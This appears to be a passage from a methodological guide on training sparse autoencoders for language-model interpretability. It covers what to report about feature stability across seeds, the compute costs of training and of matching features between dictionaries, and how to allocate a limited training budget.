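5. How closely the activity of matched features agrees on new text.
6. For each named feature, how many of the other runs contain a match, and what happened when someone changed or removed it.
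7. For each practical task, the result on fresh data, next to the results for raw activations and for the simplest rule that might work.

Nearly all of the computation goes into training. Training an SAE with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions on 500 million tokens takes roughly 7.5 × 10^16 operations. Finding every feature's nearest neighbour in a second dictionary takes about 4 × 10^11, some 180,000 times fewer. Song and colleagues paired the features of two dictionaries one-to-one, each with 65,536 features, in a few hours on an ordinary multi-core processor.

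Training SAEs with three seeds can take less than three times the computation of training with one, because several SAEs can train on the same activations as the language model produces them. For a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and SAEs with 16,384 features, running the language model takes roughly four times as much computation as training one SAE. Training three SAEs together would then take about 40% more computation in total than training one. Each SAE can receive the activations in a different order, although all three still train on the same text.

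If the budget allows only one more full SAE training run, using it for a second seed is more informative than training two seeds for half as long, because features that would settle later can look unstable after short training.
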